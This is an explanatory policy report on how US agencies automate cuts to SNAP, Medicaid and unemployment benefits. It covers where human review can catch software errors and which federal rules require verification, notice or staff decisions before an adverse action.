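# Human Review Before Automated Systems Cut Public Benefits

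## How automated systems cut benefits and where a person can check them

Public benefits in the United States help people who qualify based on income, disability, age or job loss. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) gives roughly 36 million people grocery money on a card each month. Medicaid pays for health care for people with low incomes or disabilities, and unemployment insurance replaces part of lost wages. Federal law sets the main rules, and state or county agencies decide who qualifies.

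Every state uses automation to determine eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP, according to a count by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice that Fast Company reported in *States are turning their public benefits systems over to AI*. An agency takes an adverse action when it denies, reduces, suspends or ends a person's benefit, or finds that it overpaid someone. A human review mandate requires a person to check or confirm an automated adverse action before it takes effect. Whether that check does any good depends a great deal on where in the process it happens and what the reviewer can see.

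### From a wage record to a closed case

In a hypothetical case, Dana, who has two children, left a warehouse job at the end of June, found part-time work in a school kitchen at $1,100 a month, and applied for SNAP in July. A caseworker looked at her new pay stubs and approved her. In September, the state received the warehouse's accurate wage report for April through June, which showed that she had earned $9,600 that quarter.

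A program compares the SNAP rolls with the new wage file overnight. This is a data match, a comparison of benefit records with another database to find discrepancies. Dana's case file lists her income as $1,100 a month, but the wage report works out to $3,200, so the program produces a flag, an automated signal that a case may be ineligible, overpaid or fraudulent. The eligibility software uses the higher figure, which is above the income limit for a family of three, and sets her benefit to zero. A notice goes out with instructions for an appeal and the date her benefits will stop.

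No one at the agency had to handle the case for this to happen, but someone could have reviewed it at every step. Before the match ran, officials chose which records to compare, how old a record could be, and how large a gap would trigger a flag. Those settings matter because, as Axios noted in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, slightly different income figures on two aid applications can be enough to push eligible people out of a program.

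After the flag appeared, a caseworker could have opened the file, seen the July application date, and called the warehouse or written to Dana. After the recalculation, a caseworker could have worked out her income again from current pay stubs and rejected the result. Before the notice went out, a supervisor could have compared it with the evidence. Once the card is empty, Dana has to take the next step herself.

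The flag is probably the best of these moments for a person to review the case, because no one has yet decided whether she still has this job. After the recalculation, the reviewer sees a finished answer with a dollar figure.

### Three kinds of software and their errors

The software that closed Dana's case was a rules-based system, which only applies rules that people have written and does not learn from data. It followed its programmers' instructions but used stale data. A match can also combine the records of two different people, putting a stranger's wages in the wrong file. Programmers can also get the rule itself wrong, and the same mistake may then affect everyone in the same circumstances.

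Michigan has an ongoing dispute over that last kind of error. The state denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, a disabled woman with a rare inflammatory arthritis, and an attorney who helped her overturn the denial traced it to an IT error, according to the KFF Health News investigation *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026). The investigation found that the state's eligibility system had put people with disabilities in less comprehensive coverage or denied them coverage altogether. Deloitte, the consulting firm that operates the system, said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials of this kind, and the state said it knew of no widespread problem. A caseworker reviewing one file would struggle to settle who is right, because a coding error shows up most clearly across many similar cases.

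A statistical or machine-learning system uses past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to contain an error or fraud. Nevada, for example, spent about $1 million on software that gives potential SNAP errors a risk score so that workers can start with the most likely ones, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The score is a prediction, so a case with a high score may contain no error or fraud.

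A larger share of a tool's flags will be wrong when the problem it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases involve fraud, and that a tool flags 90 percent of the fraudulent cases and 5 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 90 fraudulent cases and 495 honest ones, so about 85 percent of its flags will be wrong. If the tool is equally accurate at finding ordinary payment errors, and 1,000 of the 10,000 cases contain one, it will flag 900 cases correctly and 450 wrongly, so a third of its flags will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, made the same point about rare fraud and false flags in Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*.

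Generative AI produces text. An agency can use it to list places where the pay stubs, letters and caseworker notes in a file seem to conflict. Its typical error is inventing a fact, such as a second job that isn't in any of the documents.

Each of these errors needs different evidence to expose it.

| Error | How it arises | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data | A true record describes an earlier month or job | The dates on the record, next to current pay stubs |
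| Mistaken identity | The match joins two people's records | Full identifying details, or a call to the employer |
| Miscoded rule | The program departs from the law or policy manual | A calculation by hand, and a look at similar cases |
| False prediction | A sound case resembles past cases with errors | A full review, since a bare score points to no fact |
| Invented fact | A generative tool reports something not in the file | The original document |

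A reviewer who sees only the final result can't detect any of them. Sometimes the agency itself has little more information. Kevin De Liban, the founder of TechTonic Justice, sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined Medicaid home-care benefits. He told Axios that the state had used it for more than a year and a half before anyone on staff could explain how it worked.

### Four checks that people confuse

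"A human reviews every case" can mean at least four things, and they protect Dana to very different degrees.

Human review can mean that an official makes the decision. In SNAP, for example, federal law lets only merit personnel (public employees hired under civil service rules) certify households. But an official can have full authority over Dana's case and still decide it from one screen that shows $3,200 a month.

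Independent verification means checking the data behind an adverse action against a second source before taking the action. In Dana's case, that meant calling the warehouse, which would have saved her benefit no matter who made the final decision. Verification would not catch a miscoded rule, because the calculation can be wrong even when the income figure is correct.

The agency can also ask the household first, since Dana knows better than anyone when she left the warehouse. But this check depends on her answer. If the letter goes to an old address, or her reply sits unopened at the agency, the software may close the case because no answer is on file. The amount of mail an agency handles can grow quickly. San Diego County processed over 830,000 more mailed documents from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, according to WGCU's *They saw people losing food benefits* (2026).

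Human review can also mean only that a person is available on appeal. An appeal takes place after the agency has made its decision, and only if the household asks for one. Noon won her appeal with an attorney's help, but many people have no attorney, and some will assume the notice is correct.

The appeal is the only check that comes after the cut. An agency can combine the others. A legislator who wants Dana to keep her groceries while someone looks into the wage record has to specify which of those earlier checks the law requires, because a law that required only "human oversight" would let the agency choose the appeal.

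### Why states are automating now

Much of the current rush stems from H.R. 1, the budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. From fiscal year 2028, which starts on October 1, 2027, a state's share will depend on its payment error rate. State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* defines this rate as a state's overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by the total benefits it issued. A state with an error rate below 6 percent will pay nothing. A state will pay 5 percent of benefit costs if its error rate is from 6 percent to just under 8 percent, 10 percent if it is from 8 to just under 10 percent, and 15 percent if it is 10 percent or higher.

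Most states are above that line. News From The States reported a national rate of 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025, and Blake cites a Brookings Institution count of 35 states that could owe a share based on that year's figures. Michigan would owe more than $320 million at its 2024 rate of 9.53 percent, according to Bridge Michigan. Florida could owe $1 billion, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026).

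The timing of the charges adds to the pressure on states. The U.S. Senate's *An Act to provide for reconciliation* (2025) lets a state choose whether its 2025 or 2026 error rate sets its first charge. From fiscal 2029, the charge depends on the rate from three years earlier. The 2026 rate can therefore set the charge for two years in a row, which helps explain why states wanted new tools working during 2026. Oddly, the six states with the highest error rates and the District of Columbia get a delay, as CBPP (2026), a Washington research group, pointed out.

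Supporters of the cost share have a fair point about the trend in error rates, which averaged 6.6 percent from 2017 to 2019, according to AEI (2026). AEI, a conservative think tank, calls the cost share blunt but necessary. Opponents object to how error rates are measured. In a letter that KJZZ covered in *Mayes, coalition of attorneys general ask incoming lawmakers to stop further SNAP* (2026), 21 attorneys general asked for repeal or a delay of at least two years. They argued that an unlucky sample could give a state with a true rate of 8 percent a much higher measured rate.

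For human review, the error rate's precision matters less than its omission of wrongful closures and denials. Auditors calculate the rate from a sample of households receiving SNAP, so a wrongful cut to Dana's benefit counts as an underpayment, but a wrongful closure of her case doesn't count because she is no longer in the group. The government measures wrongful denials separately, but the new charge does not depend on them. The ACLU of Michigan's letter *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues that this gives states a reason to err toward denial, though it offers no proof that any state has acted on that incentive. Still, a reviewer who prevents the closure of an eligible household's case does not lower the state's error rate, and one who lets an overpayment through can raise it.

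The same law makes reviewers more expensive for states. Starting in fiscal 2027, the federal government will pay a quarter of a state's cost of running SNAP, down from half, according to USDA's *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025).

Agencies also have more to check. H.R. 1 extended SNAP's time-limited work rules to adults up to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, and it ended exceptions for veterans, homeless people and some young adults who had left foster care. For Medicaid, states are hurrying to update their computer systems to verify employment, KFF Health News reported, and Axios expects stricter work requirements and more frequent renewals in 2027. Software does not always reduce the staff's workload. In Franklin County, Ohio, a county official said workers had to do much more casework by hand because the state's benefit system could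 not incorporate the new rules quickly, according to Agri-Pulse.

About five million people have left SNAP since H.R. 1 passed. The law itself tightened eligibility, so the drop is weak evidence about the effects of automation.

### Michigan's case-reading tool

Michigan's response includes the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, which combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for errors and inconsistencies in SNAP cases before the agency approves them. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of the state's health department, told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that the department had completed 17,500 of these reviews in three months. In about 1,500 of them, he said, the tool had found more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is roughly $100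 per review, but Blake attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 per review. These are potential errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly.

The department says that the tool flags discrepancies and that an eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision. Of the four checks, Michigan promises that an official decides. The department also tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching. It does not say in its public statements whether a specialist must confirm a flagged discrepancy with a second source, or ask the applicant about it, before denying or lowering a benefit.

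The type of AI is not entirely clear either. MiCARA runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for both generative and machine-learning applications, while the department says only that it does not process cases with "public-facing generative AI", according to Michigan Advance. A reviewer needs to know which type is used, because checking for an invented fact takes different evidence than checking for a false prediction.

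Officials in Nevada and West Virginia likewise say that their software assists caseworkers and does not replace them, and Nevada says that its system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Florida's legislature used more ambitious wording when it told the state's benefits agency to hire a vendor capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations" (Florida Phoenix, *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise*, 2026). That phrase does not specify who makes the correction. Florida's error rate has since risen in monthly reports, but those figures don't show whether the tool works, because they end in May 2026 and the agency signed its contract in September.

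Keeping a specialist responsible for the decision guards against a machine acting alone, but the specialist may still agree with the machine too easily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rubber-stamping is approving automated decisions without examining them closely enough to find errors. Gilman told Michigan Advance that reviewers need to understand the limits of these systems to avoid deferring to them. Michigan has reason to take this advice seriously because its earlier unemployment fraud system wrongly accused about 40,000 people.

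On July 30, 2026, the ACLU of Michigan asked the department for its procedures for staff review of AI flags, information on its staff training, and any records on whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output. It also asked how many cases that went through the tool ended in a grant, a denial or a recalculation.

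## Federal program rules on checks before a cut

Federal rules set the minimum steps a state must take to check a flag in each program. Most of these rules require a second source of evidence or a question to the household, but do not specify whether a person or software must do the work. Only the unemployment insurance rules bar software from deciding certain cases alone.

### Data matches and the Privacy Act

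Congress set the broadest rule in 1988, when it added protections for computer matching to the Privacy Act (5 U.S.C. § 552a). They cover computerized comparisons that use federal records to check someone's eligibility for a federal benefit or to recover a payment. An agency may not "suspend, terminate, reduce, or make a final denial" of a benefit because of such a match until it has "independently verified the information". It must also notify the person of what it found and that they can contest it, then wait for the program's response period to end, or 30 days if the program has none.

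Independent verification here means that the agency must investigate and confirm the particular facts behind the cut. Where relevant, these include the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had the use of it, and when. In Dana's case, checking the timing would have exposed the error.

The statute allows one exception to verification. Each federal agency that takes part in matching has a data integrity board, a panel of senior officials that approves its matching agreements. The board may excuse verification only when the data are "limited to identification and amount of benefits paid" by the agency that supplied them, and only with "a high degree of confidence" that they are accurate. For example, if the Social Security Administration reports that it pays a man $900 a month, a state may be able to rely on that figure. The board could not excuse verification of wages paid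 by an employer. Even when the board grants an exception, the agency still has to send the notice and wait.

Congress excluded some matches from the rule, including those that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or its inspector general runs to look for fraud, waste and abuse. It also excluded matches for tax administration and those that a criminal enforcement agency runs after opening an investigation of a named person. An agency may act at once if it determines that waiting could threaten public health or safety.

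The Privacy Act doesn't cover Dana's case because her state compared its own SNAP rolls with its own wage file, and the Act covers only matches that involve at least one set of federal records. A SNAP regulation, 7 CFR 273.2(f)(9), does apply. It treats state wage data as unverified, so before the state cuts the benefit, it must confirm the amount of the income, whether the household had access to it, and when. The state can contact the employer or write to the household, which then has 10 days to answer. The state broke this rule when it closed Dana's case. If it had written to her and received no reply, it could have gone ahead with the notice.

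Both rules place the duty to verify on "the agency" without specifying a caseworker. In principle, software could send the employer a query and read the reply, but in practice a person usually has to call the employer.

The Privacy Act rule is enforced mainly between agencies. A federal agency must stop supplying records if it has reason to believe that the state is skipping verification, and it may not renew a matching agreement unless the state certifies that it has complied. Cutting off a whole state's data is drastic, and it does nothing for a household that has already lost its benefit. Civil suits under the Act are against federal agencies, so someone whose benefit a state has cut will usually need another legal basis for a claim. The agreements are still useful to lawyers and auditors, because each one must set out the verification procedures and any assessments of the records' accuracy,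 and the agency must give a copy to anyone who asks.

### Who may decide a SNAP case

SNAP has the most specific federal rules on who must conduct the review. The U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, explains in *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024) that the Food and Nutrition Act and 7 CFR 272.4(a) require merit personnel to interview applicants, determine eligibility and set benefit levels. USDA also allows only merit personnel to act on new information that could change a household's benefit. A contractor may run a data match but can only leave a note or alert that would "require a merit personnel caseworker to follow up" with the household.

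USDA set these limits because it had seen "systemic failures" when states used private contractors for parts of certification. Too many people handled each case, and many of the contractors' staff did not know the program well enough. The federal government lost substantial sums, and many households suffered. A state that gives reserved tasks to contractors now risks losing federal money for its administrative costs.

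The merit rule would not have required anyone to call the warehouse about Dana's job. She would have had to rely on the verification rule for that, and the two rules work best together.

USDA is now willing to test exceptions to the merit rule. In March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods where no other law requires a particular one. USDA is reviewing how that advice fits with the Food and Nutrition Act. Meanwhile, USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of May 14, invited states to request demonstration projects that use non-merit staff "for certification actions". It names no project that USDA has approved. Under such a waiver, a person would still be involved in the decision, but that person could work for a contractor. A state's promise that "an eligibility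 specialist" decides every case would then no longer guarantee a decision by a public employee.

### Which SNAP tools need permission

The merit rule does not settle what a bot may do, because a bot is neither a public employee nor a contractor. USDA addressed this in a January 2024 memo, which it revised on February 24, 2025. The current version, USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), distinguishes tools that a state must tell USDA about from tools that USDA must approve before the state uses them. To notify USDA, a state must file at least 120 days before the change and include an analysis of the likely effects.

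The memo's table lists 13 tools in eight states that USDA has acknowledged under the notification procedure. Many are chatbots and phone agents that answer questions about a case, and one scans documents. The tools that come closer to making decisions work in quite different ways.

Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico use automation to process no-change periodic reports, the forms on which a household confirms partway through its certification period that nothing has changed. If the report is complete and shows no change, the software processes it and the benefit continues. If anything is missing or different, the software creates a task for a merit worker, so software alone handles only cases in which no one loses benefits.

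Georgia uses a bot to "prepare, but not certify" some renewals. When a household has supplied all its documents electronically, the bot fills in the information and flags mismatches between the application and the existing record. A merit worker then reviews the case and recertifies the household. This saves the worker time, but the bot's flags also determine which discrepancies stand out.

Texas's bot is the only tool in the table that starts an adverse action. It collects death data from the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration and looks for "a perfect match" in the eligibility system. If those records list the only member of a household as dead, the bot updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action. USDA mentions no worker at any step in its description of the process.

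Limiting the bot to people who live alone makes some sense, because when someone in a larger household dies, a person has to recalculate the survivors' benefit. But if the death record is wrong, someone who lives alone has no one else in the household to correct it. She has until the cut takes effect to object, provided the notice reaches her.

The memo requires bots to comply with existing merit personnel and privacy rules, but it does not explain how the Texas bot does so. If Texas receives the Social Security death data through a federal matching program, the Privacy Act calls for independent verification. A data integrity board could not waive that verification, because a death record is not a benefit amount. Texas could argue that its two sources verify each other, but a mistaken death report can spread from one database to another.

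Prior approval covers "AI or any other type of advanced automation technology" that the notification section does not mention. USDA's examples are tools that use machine learning and tools that use logic to flag records for review beyond standard case processing. A simple rules-based system can therefore need approval if it adds extra flags. Michigan's case-reading tool, MiCARA, appears to fall into the prior approval category.

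To get approval, a state must explain how the tool will affect access to the program, the duties of merit personnel, security, fairness and privacy. It must also show how it will limit bias, monitor accuracy, and audit the tool's actions in a particular case if the household appeals. The memo does not require the state to report how many flags are wrong or how often workers reject them. A tool that would depart from SNAP regulations also needs a waiver, and one that would conflict with the Food and Nutrition Act needs a demonstration project with a rigorous evaluation.

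Oddly, Texas only had to notify USDA of a bot that sends adverse notices, while a state needs permission for software that merely suggests which cases a worker should read. USDA's reason is that a bot that follows fixed rules is predictable, while a learning system may introduce unintended bias. USDA's original memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), added that bots are "not much different" from the eligibility systems states already use. But predictability does not help someone whose record is wrong. A legislator who wants to protect households would do better to sort tools by their effect on the household than by how the software works.

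The 2025 revision did not change the table or the line between notification and approval. It removed a reference to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI and dropped "equity" from the list of factors that USDA had considered, though states must still describe how they will monitor a tool's "accuracy and equity". The current memo carries a warning that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorizes it or a contract includes it. The duty to notify USDA of major changes has a firmer legal basis because it comes from a regulation, 7 CFR 272.15.

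That regulation also gives USDA some data on what happens after a state makes a major change. In a January 2026 notice, *A Review of Major Changes in Program Design and Management Evaluation Systems*, USDA says it has seen a "noticeable rise" in reports of changes involving bots and non-merit staff. It expects 20 states to file 40 notifications a year, and 33 of those to qualify as major changes. For each of the 33, the state must file quarterly reports from the quarter before the change until a year after full implementation, with separate results for households with an elderly or disabled member.

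These reports could reveal a sudden problem, such as a slowdown in processing for disabled applicants. They are less likely to show whether reviewers stop wrongful cuts, because the required data mainly measure application processing. USDA can ask for more, including data on payment accuracy, but it expects to do so for only one state a year.

### USDA's advice on rubber-stamping

In April 2024, USDA (2024) published a framework for state and local use of AI in its nutrition programs that addresses human review much more directly. It advises that AI systems "should not directly make adverse decisions", such as denying, reducing or ending benefits. When AI informs one of these decisions, a properly trained person with the authority to change the outcome should "validate each recommendation" and answer for it. Under the framework, watching a batch process to confirm that it ran does not count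 as human review.

In the framework, USDA also warned that a human approval step can become "a 'rubber stamp' without the expected scrutiny" if an agency designs it badly. It told agencies to give reviewers a reasonable workload and to train them to calculate a benefit without the tool. It also recommended observing reviewers under real conditions to measure automation bias. Under the framework, if staff are accepting the tool's output without proper scrutiny, the agency should stop using the AI until it has redesigned the process and retrained staff.

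This framework is the most useful federal text for an official who wants the review to change outcomes, but it has two serious limits. Its provisions are recommendations, so a household cannot win a case by showing that a state ignored them. It also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as the program that closed Dana's case and the Texas bot. USDA "strongly encouraged" states to apply the same principles to such systems, but a state could follow the framework fully and still let its rules-based software cut benefits without human review.

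The framework's current standing is also doubtful. USDA wrote it to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The automation memo that USDA revised a month later does not mention the framework. A state can still follow the framework's advice as good practice, but a lawyer should not present it as a current federal requirement. The White House memoranda of 2024 and 2025 are a separate matter because they govern federal agencies' own use of AI.

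### A million flags from Washington

States now have to handle flags that they did not generate. In May 2025, USDA directed states to hand over their SNAP eligibility data, and a year later USDA (2026) published preliminary findings from the records of 28 states and Guam. USDA compared the records with Social Security data, immigration status records and its own list of disqualified recipients, and searched them for duplicates and implausible identities.

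| Type of flag | Records flagged | What the flag shows |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder Social Security number | 441,572 | The file has a number such as 111-11-1111 |
| Duplicate within a state | 247,575 | The same number appears more than once |
| Deceased | 185,986 | Social Security records list the person as dead |
| Duplicate across states | 108,670 | The same number appears in more than one state |
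| No Social Security number | 26,333 | The state's data contain no number |
| Disqualified but active | 4,442 | A person on the disqualification list still appears active |

The flags total just over a million. USDA estimates "at least $3 billion a year of potential fraud, waste, and abuse", although the six categories in its findings add up to about $2.3 billion. It calculated the amounts by multiplying each count by $2,256, a year of benefits for one person, so it assumed that every flagged record represents a full year of improper payments.

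Many flags will have other explanations. A placeholder number could belong to a newborn whose real number has not arrived, and a duplicate could be a typing error or a family that has moved between states. The data also reflected the rolls as of July 1, 2025, so some cases would have closed or changed by the time a state looked at them. A match should find a person who is collecting SNAP in two states, but it cannot tell that person apart from someone whose number a clerk mistyped.

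USDA acknowledges that states have to check the flags, and says it is working with them to "verify and, where appropriate, take action on the flags". It asked states to review a sample of each type of flag and report how well the flagging worked, and encouraged them to report the final outcome of each case they reviewed. The preliminary report does not include an error rate for the flags. If USDA publishes the states' results, they will provide the first real measure of how often the flags are wrong.

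The Privacy Act probably applies here too. USDA holds the states' data in a federal system of records, the National SNAP Information Database, and compares it with other federal records to check eligibility, which seems to fit the statute's definition of a matching program. In a June notice, USDA (2026) said the database is meant to help "validate the accuracy of eligibility determinations" and revised the terms on which it may disclose the records. A state should therefore verify the facts, send a notice and wait before it closes a case because of one of these flags. Checking a sample can show how reliable a type of flag is, but it does not verify the cases outside the sample.

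### When a correct match is still not enough

In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that Michigan violated federal law by automatically disqualifying people from benefits when their details matched a police database of outstanding felony warrants. Federal law bars people with warrants from SNAP only if they are "fleeing to avoid prosecution" or custody, or have violated probation or parole. The court reasoned that a warrant does not show that someone is fleeing. It also found that the state's notices did not give people enough information to contest the decision.

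Walter Barry, the lead plaintiff, had warrants in his name for crimes committed by someone who had used his identity. An identity check would have exposed that mistake, but it would not have made the policy lawful. Other people in the case could have had genuine warrants and still been eligible, perhaps because they did not know the warrants existed. The state needed someone to check whether a warrant legally disqualified the person, as well as whether it was really theirs.

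The case also matters because recipients, not a federal agency, enforced the rule. The Sixth Circuit allowed them to sue under section 1983, the civil rights statute that lets people sue state officials for violating federal rights. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the Supreme Court took a narrow view of when people can use section 1983 to enforce the conditions of federal spending programs. A SNAP recipient who brought Barry's statutory claim today would therefore face a stronger objection, though a claim that the notice violated due process would rest on the Constitution instead.

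### Medicaid's duty to ask the person

Medicaid rules encourage states to automate decisions that keep people covered. Under 42 CFR 435.916, a state must renew coverage "without requiring information from the individual" if it can do so using reliable data it already has. If the data are insufficient, the state sends a renewal form and must give people whose eligibility depends on income at least 30 days to return it.

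Under 42 CFR 435.952, a state may not deny, end or reduce coverage because of electronic data "unless the agency has sought additional information from the individual" and has given notice and hearing rights. If the income a person reports and the database's figure are both under the income limit, the state must treat them as compatible and may not ask the person for more information. If one is over the limit and the other is under it, the state must ask for an explanation or further evidence.

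Suppose Dana also had Medicaid and the old warehouse wages put her over the limit. The state would have to ask her about them before it ended her coverage, and a short statement that she left the job in June might be enough. But software could send the request and, if she didn't reply by the deadline, close the case without a caseworker opening the file.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) can withhold federal funds from a state that breaks these rules, and anyone who loses coverage can ask for a fair hearing. Like the Privacy Act, the rule requires a check but does not specify who must carry it out.

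A new work requirement will strain this approach. H.R. 1 requires many adults to show 80 hours a month of work or other approved activities. States must start enforcing the requirement by January 1, 2027, under *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), an interim final rule that CMS issued in June. According to the National Law Review, states must look for proof in electronic data before they ask the person for anything. They can use employment information, school records and medical claims.

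According to the *RAN Explainer* (2026), a guide from the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), both the data-first approach and a 30-day noncompliance process come from H.R. 1 itself. If a state cannot verify that someone has met the requirement, it must send a notice and allow 30 days for the person to show compliance or an exemption. Someone who already has coverage keeps it during that time. Before ending coverage, the state must also check whether the person qualifies on any other basis and offer a hearing.

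These steps prevent a state from treating a failed data match as final. Missing data are weak evidence, since a house cleaner paid in cash may work full time and never appear in a wage file. But the statute does not require a caseworker to read her case before coverage ends, and she must supply proof herself if the data cannot confirm her work.

CMS projects that 2.3 million people will lose Medicaid in 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The agency assumes that 9 percent of enrollees will lose coverage because they do not meet the requirement, and that another 6 percent will lose it because of administrative or paperwork barriers. On those assumptions, two out of every five people who lose coverage will lose it because of such barriers. The totals depend on how states set up their systems, and the Congressional Budget Office has a higher long-term estimate of about 5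 million a year after 2028, compared with CMS's 3.2 million. Under either estimate, many people will never successfully answer, even if states have a duty to ask them. A caseworker who reads their files before the cut might find proof that the automated search missed.

HHS published a plan for state use of AI in benefit programs in April 2024, under the same executive order as USDA's framework. The plan offered recommendations and, like USDA's framework, lost its basis when the order was revoked. A Medicaid agency that wants a firm legal reason to check before a cut can find one in the regulations.

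### Unemployment insurance bars some automated decisions

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015), a letter to state workforce agencies usually known as UIPL 01-16, contains the strictest rule. States may not use automated systems to find an overpayment or fraud "without the input of agency staff". For fraud, the "determination may not be made by an automated system" at all. The department reasons that a fraud finding requires someone to judge credibility and intent.

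Staff must independently verify any match before making a decision, even one the Privacy Act does not cover. They must tell the claimant what the match showed and give them a chance to respond. If the claimant's account conflicts with other evidence, staff must contact the claimant again, explain the conflict and allow a rebuttal. Meanwhile, the state must generally keep paying anyone it has already found eligible unless it can make a timely decision that the person is ineligible.

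The department later answered states' questions in an attachment to the letter, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*. It defined verification as evidence from "a different source, such as the employer or the claimant", and said that checking the match against another database is not enough. An unemployment program therefore could not rely on two death databases, the way the Texas SNAP bot does. Even when an employer supplied the original wage record, the state must contact that employer, or make a reasonable attempt to, before it establishes an overpayment.

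The answers also address the calculation that hurt Dana, whose state spread a quarter's wages evenly over three months. In unemployment insurance, a state that has only a quarterly total may not divide it among the weeks to calculate an overpayment, because it does not know what the person earned each week. It must ask both the employer and the claimant for weekly figures. If one of them supplies earnings for a pay period of a month or less, the state may divide that amount after trying again to get the weekly figures.

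One exception for software lets a state issue a non-fraud overpayment decision without further staff action if it made a reasonable attempt to reach the claimant, gave adequate notice and received no reply. The state must also have enough information from the employer or another party to establish the overpayment and its amount for each week. The department refused to allow a similar exception for fraud.

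This exception is easier to defend than a closure for silence alone, because the state still needs evidence that the overpayment happened. Its weakness is that the claimant may never have seen the notice. The department tries to reduce that risk by requiring states to document their attempts at contact, which should include email or phone if the agency has those details. A state that has warned a claimant of the consequences may also stop current payments when the claimant ignores a request for information, but it may not treat the silence as proof that earlier payments were wrong.

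The department's page for the letter, *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-16*, lists it as active with an expiration date of "Continuing". The letter's authority comes from the Social Security Act, which makes fair procedures a condition of the federal grants that pay for state administration. The department can therefore put a state's grant at risk. Claimants can also appeal. States cannot pass the responsibility to a vendor, because the department will not certify commercial products in advance and may later find that one violates federal law.

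### The rules side by side

The table lists a rule as requiring a human reviewer only if its text assigns the work to staff. In the table, "the agency" means that the rule lets the state choose whether a person or a program does the work.

| Rule | Check before the cut | Who must do it | What falls outside | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act, 5 U.S.C. 552a(p) | Independent verification, notice and time to contest | The agency | Matches with no federal records; HHS fraud matches; benefit amounts that a board exempts from verification | Federal agencies that supply data; data integrity boards |
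| SNAP wage-match rule, 7 CFR 273.2(f)(9) | Confirmation of amount, access and period | The agency | Data that the rule treats as verified on arrival, such as Social Security benefits | USDA; households through appeals |
| SNAP merit personnel rule | A decision on eligibility and benefit level | Merit personnel | Contractors' support tasks; any demonstration projects that USDA approves | USDA, through federal funding |
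| USDA automation memo | Notice to USDA or its prior approval; no set review of each case | The state agency | Ordinary eligibility systems already in use | USDA |
| USDA AI framework of 2024 | Validation of each adverse recommendation | A trained person with authority to override | Software that only follows written rules | No one; it is advice of doubtful current standing |
| Medicaid data rule, 42 CFR 435.952 | A request to the person for more information, then notice | The agency | Differences that do not affect eligibility | CMS; enrollees through hearings |
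| Medicaid work requirement | A data search, notice, 30 days to respond and a search for other grounds | The agency | People whom the law exempts | CMS; enrollees through hearings |
| Unemployment letter UIPL 01-16 | Verification from a different source and a chance to respond | Agency staff, always for fraud | Some non-fraud overpayments when the claimant does not reply | Labor Department, through grants; claimants through appeals |

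## The White House memoranda of 2024 and 2025

The rules described so far apply mainly to states, but federal agencies decide some benefits themselves, including Social Security disability and veterans' benefits. Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) have governed how those agencies may use AI. Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, issued the first, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), in March 2024. Russell Vought, who holds the post under President Trump, rescinded it on April 3, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21).

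Neither memorandum has required a person to confirm each adverse action before it takes effect. Young's 2024 memorandum came closer to doing so, and Vought's 2025 memorandum leaves more of the choice to each agency.

### The two memoranda compared

Both memoranda define a category of AI that can seriously affect people and list minimum practices for using it. An agency that does not follow the practices must stop using the AI, unless an exception applies. Each agency's chief AI officer oversees the process and can waive individual practices.

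| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting AI, with a separate category for safety | High-impact AI, a single category |
| Benefit uses presumed to be in the category | AI that controls or significantly influences eligibility, revocation, fraud detection or penalties | AI that is a principal basis for decisions on applications, continued eligibility, fraud or penalties |
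| Human oversight before action | The agency identifies decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight | The agency ensures oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
| Notice to the person | The agency tells people when AI results in an adverse decision about them | No such duty |
| Human consideration and appeal | "Timely human consideration" for people who contest the result, where practicable | "Timely human review" and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
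| Opt-out | A human alternative where practicable, except for tools used solely against fraud, cyberattacks or crime | None, except in pilots "when possible" |
| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The same test |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for agencies | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

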